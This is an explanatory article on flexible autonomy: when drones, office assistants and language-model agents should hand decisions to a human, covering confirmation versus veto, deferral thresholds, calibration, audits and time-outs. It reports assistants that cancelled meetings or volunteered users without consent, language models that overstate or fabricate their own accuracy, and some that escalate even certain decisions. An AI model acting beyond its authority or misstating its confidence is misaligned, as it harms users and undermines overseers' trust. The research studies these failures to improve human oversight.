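# Flexible autonomy: when autonomous agents must ask a human to confirm a decision

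## What is flexible autonomy?

Flexible autonomy is a design for software agents, drones and robots in which the machine makes some decisions alone and involves a person closely in others. It is hardest to design well when a wrong action would cause serious harm but a delay would also cause harm, such as when a drone's camera has found a possible military target.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team of search drones shares one operator, who answers the drones' questions. The drones examine 1,000 objects an hour. Of these, 100 are lawful targets, meaning that the law of war permits an attack on them, and the other 900 are things such as tractors, ambulances and sheds. A detector, the program that classifies what the cameras see, flags objects as proposed targets. It flags 90 of the lawful targets and 90 of the other objects, so the operator receives 180 flags an hour and needs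 30 seconds for each.

Half of those flags are wrong. The detector classifies 90% of the objects in each group correctly, but there are nine times as many non-targets as targets, so it flags equal numbers of both. One person also can't keep up with the flags. At 30 seconds each, an hour's 180 flags take 90 minutes to answer, so the operator gets through 120 in that hour and 60 remain. Without the detector, a person working at the same pace would need eight hours and twenty minutes to look at all 1,000 objects from each hour of flying.

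Each drone in the case is an agent, which here means a program, drone or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Several agents that work in the same surroundings and affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. In a handover, an agent passes one decision to a person, as a drone does when it sends a flag and leaves the verdict to the operator.

### In, on and out of the loop

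Under a rule of confirmation, the drone does not attack until the operator says yes. Under a veto, it attacks unless the operator says no in time, so the attack goes ahead if the operator does not answer.

Engineers and officials often describe the same arrangements by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve each action (confirmation). A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an action (veto). When the human is *out of* the loop, the agent decides and acts without anyone having the chance to intervene.

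The invented numbers show how far apart these are. Suppose that the operator judges every flag correctly and answers flags in the order in which they arrive, so that about half of the 120 answered flags are real targets. Suppose also that the 60 unanswered flags run out of time. The hourly results are then:

| Rule | Place of the operator | Targets attacked | Other objects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
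| Confirmation | In the loop | 60 | 0 |
| Veto | On the loop | 90 | 30 |
| No handover | Out of the loop | 90 | 90 |

Under confirmation, the overload lets 30 real targets escape even though the detector found them, whereas under a veto it leads to 30 attacks on things that nobody may lawfully attack. Ten more targets escape under every rule because the detector never flags them. These figures assume that the operator is always right, which is generous, if only because people tend to accept a machine's proposals without enough checking (automation bias).

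The loop terms are also looser than the two rules. An operator who presses "yes" every five seconds is still nominally in the loop.

A flexible design can use different rows of the table for different decisions. The drones might choose their own routes without telling anyone, fly home on low battery unless the operator objects, and attack only after the operator approves. The allocation can also change during a mission, for instance when the operator has to deal with something more urgent.

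### From adjustable autonomy to human-agent collectives

The idea goes back to at least 1992, when Evans and colleagues wanted agents that would sometimes work alone and sometimes under direction. Such an agent's autonomy varies with the situation instead of staying at a level the designer set when building it.

By the late 1990s, the more common name was adjustable autonomy. *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, the proceedings of a 1999 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, lists 25 papers on subjects including refineries, factory cells, route advice for drivers and the operation of a space telescope. Two of the titles contain "flexible autonomy", so both names were in use at the same time.

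Research in this period added reasons for an agent to hand over a decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011, first published in 2002) define adjustable autonomy as entities "dynamically varying their own autonomy" by transferring control over decisions in key situations. They also review the triggers that other researchers had tried. Some agents handed over a decision when a person's choice had the higher expected value, and others when their own uncertainty was high. Others did so only when an error could do significant harm, or when they could not make the decision themselves. All of these designs try to get good decisions without pestering the user, but the two aims conflict. A person often knows better than the agent, but every question interrupts that person, who may not be able to answer.

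Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) extended the idea from a single user with a single assistant to what they call human-agent collectives, which are groups of people and software agents that form for a task, work together and then disband. Such a group needs flexible autonomy, among other things. They define it as letting agents act "in a completely autonomous way without reference to humans" on some occasions and under much closer human guidance on others.

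Their example is the aftermath of a natural disaster. The rescue coordinators tell a team of drones to photograph an area and not to disturb anyone until the work is done. One drone may have trouble in a tight space beside a building and ask for help. Another may find something important enough to justify interrupting the rescuers, or may send its pictures to online volunteers for analysis. As the operation grows to hundreds of people and machines, the coordinators leave more of the planning to the agents. They take some of it back when they see the agents misjudge people, for example by failing to allow for fatigue.

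The main addition here is that control runs in both directions. Agents sometimes assist people and sometimes instruct them, and Jennings and colleagues ask when software should override its users. They also want a record of who or what made each decision, so that people can later find out why a rescue went well or badly. Their article is a research agenda that presents flexible autonomy as an unsolved problem, and it gives no rule for when an agent should ask a human.

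### Scales of automation

Engineers had begun to grade automation well before anyone called it flexible. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Computers of the time could run such a machine alone for short periods and under restricted conditions, so the engineers needed terms for the levels of automation between a remote-controlled arm and a robot. Sheridan later explained in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

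It has ten levels. In outline, and applied to the drones, they run as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | In the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator watches raw video and finds the targets |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a short list, then one suggestion | The drone proposes, and the operator decides and fires |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Confirmation |
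| 6 | Allows a limited time for a refusal, then acts | Veto |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it selects to | The drone attacks and may report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone attacks, and the operator has no part in it |

Confirmation (level 5) and veto (level 6) are adjacent on this scale, but in the overloaded drone team the step from one to the other accounts for 30 unlawful attacks an hour. The numbers rank the levels and do not measure how much changes between them. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replies in the textbook that the 1978 report was never meant to give any.

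A more serious limitation is that the scale describes a whole system with one number. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drones aim their cameras and classify objects with almost no human involvement, so gathering and analysis are near the top of the scale. The choice to attack is at level 5. Once the operator approves, the drone may carry out the attack by itself, or the operator may steer the weapon by hand. Calling the whole system "level 5" would not distinguish between these two versions or show how automated the steps before the choice are.

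The operator has full authority over every attack but no influence on the 10 targets that the detector fails to flag, because they never appear on the screen. Reducing the misses would require changing the analysis, perhaps by having the detector send its doubtful cases as well, which would add to a queue that is already too long. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. In this case, the drone operator, who used to search for targets, now judges the detector's proposals.

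Shneiderman (2020) objects instead to the scale's assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. The drone team could automate more without losing control, and might even gain some. Software could collect three views of each flagged object, mark any hospital nearby and put the most urgent flags first, all without human help. If this cut the time per flag from 30 seconds to 20, the operator could answer all 180 in exactly an hour, and every attack would still need human approval.

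Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They report a "frustrating discrepancy" between predictions and real-life observations, and want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. The scales are probably best used to describe who does what, and are a poor basis for predicting how an operator will perform at level 5.

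### What several agents add

Scerri and colleagues point out that most early work on adjustable autonomy considered one agent and one user. In a team, another aim is to keep the members coordinated while a decision is pending.

Their formal statement of the problem has six parts. In the drone case, the first five are an agent (one drone), a joint activity (the search), the agent's role in that activity (covering one sector), a decision (whether this object is a target) and a set of entities able to make that decision (the drone itself and the operator). The sixth part, which a single-agent account leaves out, is the coordination constraints, or the ways in which one member's role depends on the roles of others. If two drones have to reach a ridge together, a drone that circles over a shed while it waits for an answer also delays its partner.

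In the model of Scerri and colleagues, an agent has no guarantee of when a person will reply or how good the reply will be, and it may be unable to tell whether the person has noticed the question. They tested their system in an office, where software assistants had to work out, among other things, whether their users would reach meetings on time. If an assistant asked a user who didn't reply and just kept waiting, everyone else at the meeting would have to wait too. Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single, irrevocable choice between asking and acting was too rigid for teams, and proposed that agents plan a sequence of handovers and postponements in advance.

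Questions from several agents also add up when one person has to answer them all. Suppose that six drones share the search equally, and each sends 30 flags an hour, which take 15 minutes of the operator's time. Together, the six drones need 90 minutes of the operator's time every hour. This overload can't be detected from one drone's flags alone, so a rule that weighs each question separately can overload the operator of a team, even if it is sensible for one agent with one user. To prevent this, a person or system has to take account of the whole queue.

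Having a second drone look at each object, and alerting the operator only when both detectors flag it, shortens the queue only if the drones make different errors. If their errors were independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 targets (0.9 × 0.9) and 9 of the 900 other objects (0.1 × 0.1). That makes 90 flags an hour, or 45 minutes of work, and nine in ten of them would be right. But drones on one team usually run the same detector, so if one drone mistakes a tractor under a net for a rocket launcher, every other drone that flies past may well do the same. If the errors coincide completely, the second look removes no flags, and the operator still receives 180 an hour, half of them wrong.

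Real teams will fall somewhere between these extremes, and a designer who does not know where cannot tell how strong the evidence is when two drones agree. A careless human observer might make one mistake, but the same fault produces a run of similar ones. An operator can stop the run only with evidence that the detector did not use, such as a map of farms or a radio report from someone on the ground, so looking at the same picture for 30 seconds may not be enough.

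## Which decisions should an agent hand back?

The operator of the search drones can answer 120 questions an hour and the drones produce 180, so someone has to choose which questions are worth asking. Besides the early triggers (low confidence, a high cost of error and lack of competence), a designer can use a category rule, which reserves a whole class of decisions for a person, such as irreversible acts or the use of force, however sure the agent is. Each trigger catches some errors and lets others through:

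| Trigger | What it catches in the drone case | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A blurred shape that could be a rocket launcher or a crane | A tractor that the detector classifies as a launcher with 99% confidence |
| High cost of error | Any vehicle near a hospital, however clear the picture | Errors whose cost the drone underestimates, such as an attack on a shed with people inside |
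| Lack of competence | A type of vehicle that was absent from the training pictures | Errors on familiar objects |
| Category rule | Every attack | Decisions outside the category, such as the detector's failure to flag a target |

Low confidence and lack of competence are easy to confuse. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity from novelty. An object is ambiguous if it could belong to more than one class, and novel if the machine had little or no training data for objects of that sort (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among the classes they know, so a detector trained only on trucks and tanks may give a combine harvester a 99% chance of being a tank. To catch that error, a designer needs a separate measure, such as how much the picture differs from the training pictures.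 This measure is also fallible, and might send the operator an ordinary tank in fresh paint or let through a tractor that resembles a launcher.

### The basic threshold

Confidence and the cost of error fit into one formula. Suppose that asking costs c_l, the operator's labour, and that a wrong act costs c_w. A correct act costs nothing and, for now, the operator is always right. If the agent's chance of being right is p, then acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking costs c_l whatever p is. Asking is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

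p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the handover threshold, the level of confidence below which the agent asks instead of acting. If a wrong act costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%. If it costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 98%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that only this threshold minimizes expected cost, provided that the agent's confidence is accurate.

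The reasoning is much older than today's agents. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recounts that C. K. Chow's cost-based model, published in 1970, let a classifier abstain in uncertain cases. Engineers call this a reject option.

A wrong attack and a missed target are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that a question carries a penalty of 1, a wrong attack 50 and a missed target 5. If the chance that an object is a target is q, the average penalty is 50 × (1 − q) for attacking and 5 × q for flying on. Asking then has the lowest average penalty for any q between 20% and 98%. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a scheme of this kind, with two thresholds and handovers between them. The lower threshold deserves as much attention as the upper one, because the operator never hears about the objects below it.

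The cost of a question also rises when the operator is overloaded. If it rises from 1 unit to 5, asking never has the lowest expected cost. To minimise expected cost, the drones would then attack on their own whenever q exceeds about 91%. A busier operator would therefore lead to more attacks on weaker evidence, which is a good reason not to let a cost formula alone govern the use of force.

### When the operator can be wrong

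Now let the operator be right with probability h and the agent with probability m, and let c_d be the cost of the delay. Acting still costs (1 − m) × c_w. Asking costs c_l + c_d + (1 − h) × c_w, because the operator may give the wrong answer. The agent should therefore ask only if:

h − m > (c_l + c_d)/c_w

If the operator's labour and the delay each count as a loss of 1 unit and a wrong act counts as a loss of 50, the agent should ask only when the operator is more than 4 percentage points more accurate than it is. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should ask an operator who is 95% accurate on such cases. If the operator is only 93% accurate, the agent should act without asking, even though its confidence is well below 98%.

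Whether an agent hands back a decision should depend on the operator's accuracy on that kind of case, which may differ a lot from the operator's average. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented form. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should make the decision even when it is uncertain. Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer, and show that the reject option is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every example.

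*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that errors are fewest if the machine defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best guess. A designer could apply this by training a classifier as usual, estimating the expert's accuracy separately, and comparing that estimate with the classifier's confidence. This works in principle if the classifier can learn any pattern, but real classifiers can't.

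Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with two groups of cases, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between its classes. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to fit neither well. If the designer trains it together with the rule for deferring, the expert can take the larger group and the classifier can use its one line to separate the smaller group correctly. In the drone case, an operator who knows the local farm machinery could take the objects near villages, while the detector specialises in vehicles on open ground. Adding a threshold to a finished detector can't produce this division of labour, because the detector has already been trained to handle all the objects.

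There is less evidence from real experts than there is theory. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers, while *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. The standard method, which assigns each case to one or the other, also reached 92.0%. When Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5% in the best version, with 38.2% of decisions going to a human.

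That is a large gain, but the dataset was small, and Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of several radiologists into one composite expert. They also kept the AI fixed, so the study did not test the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag recommend. A router given only the condition in question, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. On this dataset, a designer could therefore have used a table assigning each condition to the AI, the radiologist or the pair, and done as well as with a more elaborate router.

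An operator's accuracy can also change over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to such cases. A drone team that measured its operator's accuracy at the start of a shift might be handing over too many decisions by the end of it.

All of these rules give the whole decision to either the human or the machine. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can waste information when each side has only part of it. In its artificial test, the machine sees one feature of each object and the human sees another. Neither feature is enough to identify the object's class, so whichever side decides will sometimes be wrong. A drone in that position would do better to ask the operator whether there is a farm on the ridge and combine the answer with its own information.

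### Calibration

The formulas only work if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. If a well-calibrated detector classifies 100 objects with 90% confidence each, it will get about 90 of them right.

If an agent overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 98% lets it act when its real chance is only 88%. At a cost ratio of 50, acting at 88% has an expected cost of 6 units (0.12 × 50), compared with 1 unit for asking a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, since an underconfident agent asks too often.

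*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the drones often mistake tractors for launchers but never for tanks, they could use a higher confidence threshold for attacking launchers than for attacking tanks.

A tiny change in confidence scores can also greatly change how many answers a human must review. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) treats a wrong answer as ten times as bad as a review, so the threshold for accepting an answer without review is 90% confidence. Adjusting one model's scores on a set of maths problems lowered its highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. The share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero, so a reviewer would have had to check all the answers instead of about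 a quarter of them. The answers accepted before the adjustment must all have had scores just above the threshold.

### How language models decide when to ask

Each time an agent built on a language model acts, it has chosen to act rather than ask, even if nobody has given it a threshold for that choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds implied by the behaviour of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. In the main tasks, which came from four sets of records, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated more highly.

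In each trial, the model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In the main condition, the prompt also contained a signal, a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recorded how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy and fitted a straight line to the results. The accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate was the model's implicit threshold.

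These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it was certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen3.5 model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower. A company that upgrades to a larger model in the same family could therefore unintentionally change when its agent hands decisions back.

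Without the signal, each model's escalation rate indicated how accurate the model estimated itself to be. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors in both directions, as with GPT-5-mini, whose estimated accuracy was 80% and actual accuracy 78%. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one toxic-comment condition. The measure is rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

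DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. They told each one that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, allowed it more reasoning, or did both. The percentages show how often the choice to act or ask matched the 75% threshold:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
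| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. It then chose correctly in almost every test, including every test on film ratings, which were not in its training examples.

However, the prompt had given the model its accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed this information, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic properly but made up the accuracy, usually at 75–85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the made-up figure did little harm because almost any estimate leads to the same answer. At a ratio of 4, only 48–68% of the choices were correct. The training had taught the model to use a given accuracy, but not the harder skill of estimating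 one. A drone over an unfamiliar valley would need that skill, because its prompt doesn't include the detector's accuracy there.

The study also assumes that escalating always produces the right answer, so it tests the basic threshold and leaves out the operator's own errors.

### Errors that never reach the operator

A confidence trigger sends the operator only the cases about which the machine is unsure. If it is confidently wrong, nobody checks.

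How much an agent gains by handing back its least confident decisions depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model answered 1,218 test prompts and got about 89 wrong. Setting aside the least confident 20% of answers removed 64 of those errors and left 25. A rule trained to choose which answers to set aside did no detectably better than the model's own confidence, so a simple threshold is sometimes good enough. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a worse result. Its software made about 1,425 errors in 5,000 cases, and a verification step sent 27.7% of the cases to review, but about 564 of the errors, or two in five, stayed in the accepted output.

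In the drone case, suppose that the drones may attack without confirmation when the detector is at least 98% confident, and that 40 of the 180 flags an hour qualify. If 4 of those 40 are tractors under nets, the detector is right only 90% of the time on these flags, and the drones attack four tractors an hour. Even a perfect operator wouldn't notice, because the operator's queue contains only the other 140 flags.

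Random audits can reveal such errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a random sample of those above it. An error in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, because there are probably many similar errors that nobody checked. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Suppose the random checks cover 5% of the decisions above the threshold, the designer allows 10% of all errors to escape review, and the step size (which sets how fast the threshold moves) is 0.05. An error in the sample raises the threshold by 0.85, which sends nearly everything to the reviewer, and each error caught below the threshold lowers it by 0.005.

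Gibbs and colleagues prove that this method keeps the share of escaped errors close to the chosen level, even if the confidence scores are poor. With the settings above, the gap is at most 40 divided by the expected total number of errors. The share is therefore within 4 percentage points of the target when 1,000 errors are expected, but the bound guarantees nothing when only 40 are. In tests on tasks such as screening chatbot replies to unsafe requests, the share was generally close to the target. It was slightly above the target for two of the three versions on a benchmark that includes attempts to fool automated judges.

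A guarantee of this kind offers little protection against mistaken attacks. The drones' detector produces 90 wrong flags an hour, or about 1,000 in 11 hours. If 10% of them escape review, the drones will have attacked about 100 things that were not targets. Checking one in ten of the confident flags in the earlier example would stop, on average, one attack on a tractor every two and a half hours, while nine others went ahead. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is always right. Audits are best at showing that a threshold is wrong, and they suit decisions that people can reverse.

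A category rule gives a person the chance to prevent an individual error, because it applies however confident the agent is. This amounts to assuming that a wrong act is so harmful that no realistic level of confidence would justify it. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that accurate, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error, on objects like those it will encounter in use, and few designers could run that test before a war starts.

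With this rule, the operator has to review the easy cases too. If every attack needs approval, all 180 flags go back into the queue. The rule also depends on someone defining the category correctly. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that rules for handing over control should consider whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do and whether a person is available. It adds that an agent's growing autonomy should not override the limits its user has set.

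A model's own caution is a poor substitute for such a rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of their models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. With the signal, the models escalated 68% to 98% of these dilemmas, so the least cautious model decided nearly a third of them itself.

The seriousness of a wrong act does not always justify a category rule. If the machine is more accurate than the operator, asking is never the better choice under the formula for a fallible operator, however serious a wrong act would be. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs another reason, such as keeping someone answerable for the result or meeting a legal duty.

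### Leaving moral decisions to a person

An agent can easily apply a rule about irreversible acts if someone gives it a list of them. Handing back morally sensitive decisions is harder, because the agent must first recognise them. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulated pandemic, where patients had to be sent to intensive care, to a ward or home while those waiting got worse. The agent divided the patients between itself and a human, who could change the division. Seven healthcare professionals took part, though a technical fault meant that only six used this design.

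The agent scored the severity of each patient's symptoms from 1 to 3. It then adjusted the score by up to one point, based on the participant's earlier answers about whether age, profession, gender or family situation should count. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent passed both to the human.

This is a narrow definition of a moral decision. If a participant had said that patients under 60 should come first, two equally ill patients aged 50 and 70 would have different scores. The agent could then assign the last bed without asking the participant, who would never see the dilemma.

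The participants found the work faster than in a version where the agent only gave advice, and they liked being able to overrule the agent. But five of the six found it difficult to keep an overview. The agent's decisions used up beds, which limited what the participants could do for the remaining patients, and several felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. The participants had little time for the agent's explanations, and some left patients with the agent without reading its explanations. Their average rating of their own sense of responsibility fell from 4.58 to 4.16 out of 5.

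These are impressions from a handful of people, who all tried the designs in the same order, and the study did not establish whether the team made better decisions. It does identify a practical problem with handing over only the sensitive cases, since the agent's decisions on routine ones may determine what choices are left. The agent could instead have handed over every patient's case once only a few beds remained.

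A larger experiment also favours giving agents less autonomy. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, 2025), 72 people worked with a more autonomous and a less autonomous agent in simulated firefighting. Both agents allocated decisions according to moral sensitivity. Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, agreed with it more and had more control when working with it.

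## How long should an agent wait for a human answer?

An agent that hands over a decision also needs a plan for when no reply comes. Scerri and colleagues tested office assistants in the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. An early version of Friday learned from its user's answers which decisions to hand over. It then waited for as long as the user took to reply, which left colleagues waiting in meeting rooms.

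Scerri and colleagues then added a fixed time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if a user had not replied within five minutes. The assistants did better, but one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. Some failures had other causes. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too broadly from its training examples, and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

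A single time limit could not suit every decision because reply times varied so much. Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer, but about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, 63% of replies from a desk would arrive within a five-minute limit, compared with 8% of those from a handheld and less than 0.2% of those about talks. In the last two cases, the assistant was almost certain to end up deciding alone after asking.

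### Planning the wait in advance

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and postponements. Each step passes the decision to a person, returns it to the agent, or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time. The agent works through the sequence until someone makes the decision.

A string of letters describes each strategy. In H(5)A, the human (H) has five minutes to decide before the agent (A) takes over. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, takes a delay action (D) to give the human more time, and decides itself if there is still no reply. The two failed versions of Friday used H, which waits without limit, and H(5)A.

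To compare strategies, the agent needs four inputs:

- **Decision quality, Q(t):** how good a decision by each party would be at time t, allowing for both the chance of a mistake and its cost.
- **Response probability, P(t):** how likely the person is to reply at each moment.
- **Wait cost, W(t):** what the agent and its team have lost by time t because the decision is still pending.
- **The delay action:** how much time it buys and what it costs.

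A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to then. The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this amount over all the times at which the decision might come:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

If the human has until time T and the agent then decides at once, the formula has two parts:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

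A delay action changes the wait cost. Suppose that the agent takes it at time s, and that it buys v minutes at a price of c. The team has already lost W(s), and from then on the cost grows as it would have done v minutes earlier. A decision at some later time t is therefore worth:

Q(t) − W(s) + W(s − v) − W(t − v) − c

For example, let the wait cost be t²/4, with t in minutes, so that each minute adds more than the one before. Without a delay, the wait cost of a reply after six minutes is 9. If the agent uses a four-minute delay at the four-minute mark, and the delay adds 1, the total is 6: 4 for the first four minutes, 1 for the next two and 1 for the delay.

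### When to take the decision back

Suppose one of the search drones sees a blurred shape outside its sector and asks the operator whether to take a closer look. The operator's decision would be worth 10 units and the drone's own decision 6. The wait cost is again t²/4, because other drones have to wait until this one moves. The operator replies at a rate of 0.5 per minute, so the average reply time is two minutes.

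At any moment, the drone can act or wait a little longer. In the next short interval dt, the chance of a reply is 0.5 × dt, and a reply would improve the decision by 4 units, so the expected gain from waiting is 2 × dt. Over the same interval the wait cost grows by t/2 × dt. The drone should keep waiting as long as:

response rate × (human value − machine value) > rate at which wait cost grows

Here, that means 2 > t/2, so the take-back time, when the drone stops waiting and decides for itself, is 4 minutes. Setting the derivative of the two-part formula with respect to T to zero gives the same answer. The table shows what different limits are worth:

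| The drone takes the decision back | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| At once | 6 |
| After 2 minutes | 8.00 |
| After 4 minutes | 8.27 |
| After 5 minutes | 8.25 |
| Never | 8.00 |

Asking matters much more here than choosing the right limit, and a five-minute time-out loses almost nothing. But suppose the drone's own decision would be worth −10, perhaps because it might fly into closed airspace. The gap between human and machine is then 20 units, and the take-back time is 20 minutes. A five-minute limit would be worth 6.9, compared with 8.0 for the longer wait. Scerri and colleagues' model explains the failure in the office the same way. H(5)A does well when the user and the assistant decide about equally well, but very badly when the user decides ten times better.

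The rule ignores the wait cost already incurred, since acting now would not recover it. Under this rule, an agent should sometimes wait without limit. If the wait cost grew by a steady 1 unit a minute, the expected gain of 2 units a minute would always be larger, and the drone should wait however long the reply took. If the cost grew by 3 units a minute, the drone should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues similarly prove that when wait costs do not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person.

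The chance of a reply often falls during the wait, because the longer an operator stays silent, the more likely it is that they never saw the question. If the chance that they never saw it is one in five at the start, the drone should lower its estimate of the response rate as the silence continues. The take-back time is then about 2.3 minutes, compared with 4 minutes under the convenient assumption that the chance of a reply is constant.

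The drone could also arrange more time for the operator to reply. Suppose that at the four-minute mark it can release the other drones to search nearby for four minutes. This resets the growth of the wait cost to its starting point, when asking was worth 2.27 units more than acting at once, so the delay is worthwhile if arranging it loses less than 2.27 units of utility. If it loses 1 unit, the option raises the plan's expected utility only from 8.27 to 8.44, because the operator will already have replied in 86% of cases.

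Scerri and colleagues find that a delay is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. Extra time doesn't help if a reply is very unlikely, and the agent hardly needs it if a reply is very likely. They also prove that no single number of delays is always best, because each number is best for some combination of costs and reply times.

### How the office assistants performed

To put this into practice, Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, which finds the best next step for every situation an agent might be in, given what could happen afterwards. Each meeting had about 2,800 possible situations, distinguished by things such as the time and the user's location. The penalty for postponing a meeting rose with each postponement and was infinite for the fourth, so no assistant could repeat the 50 postponements.

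The best strategy depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user taking an active part and still in the office, acting at once scored 14.8 in the model, asking the user and later taking back control of the decision scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user participating passively and away from the department, the first two strategies both scored 14.6.

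Between June and December 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays by themselves. They did not repeat any of the earlier version's serious mistakes, and their remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too soon.

This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison within a single research group that included the system's designers. The model also treated every user reply as correct. Users adapted to the software too. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their assistants decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

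A simpler design was good enough for the auctions that the assistants held to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. The harm from waiting and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that always waited and then took the decision back. The code estimated how good its own decision would be from the number of bids, so it closed an auction sooner when more bids had come in. On records of three past auctions, it would have closed the bidding within a few hours of when the elaborate method did. A single strategy is reasonable if the situation hardly varies and someone has worked out the right strategy for it.

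Scerri and colleagues generated random teams with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to test whether complex plans were useful outside this office. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance and then take the decision back. Longer plans were mostly useful between these extremes.

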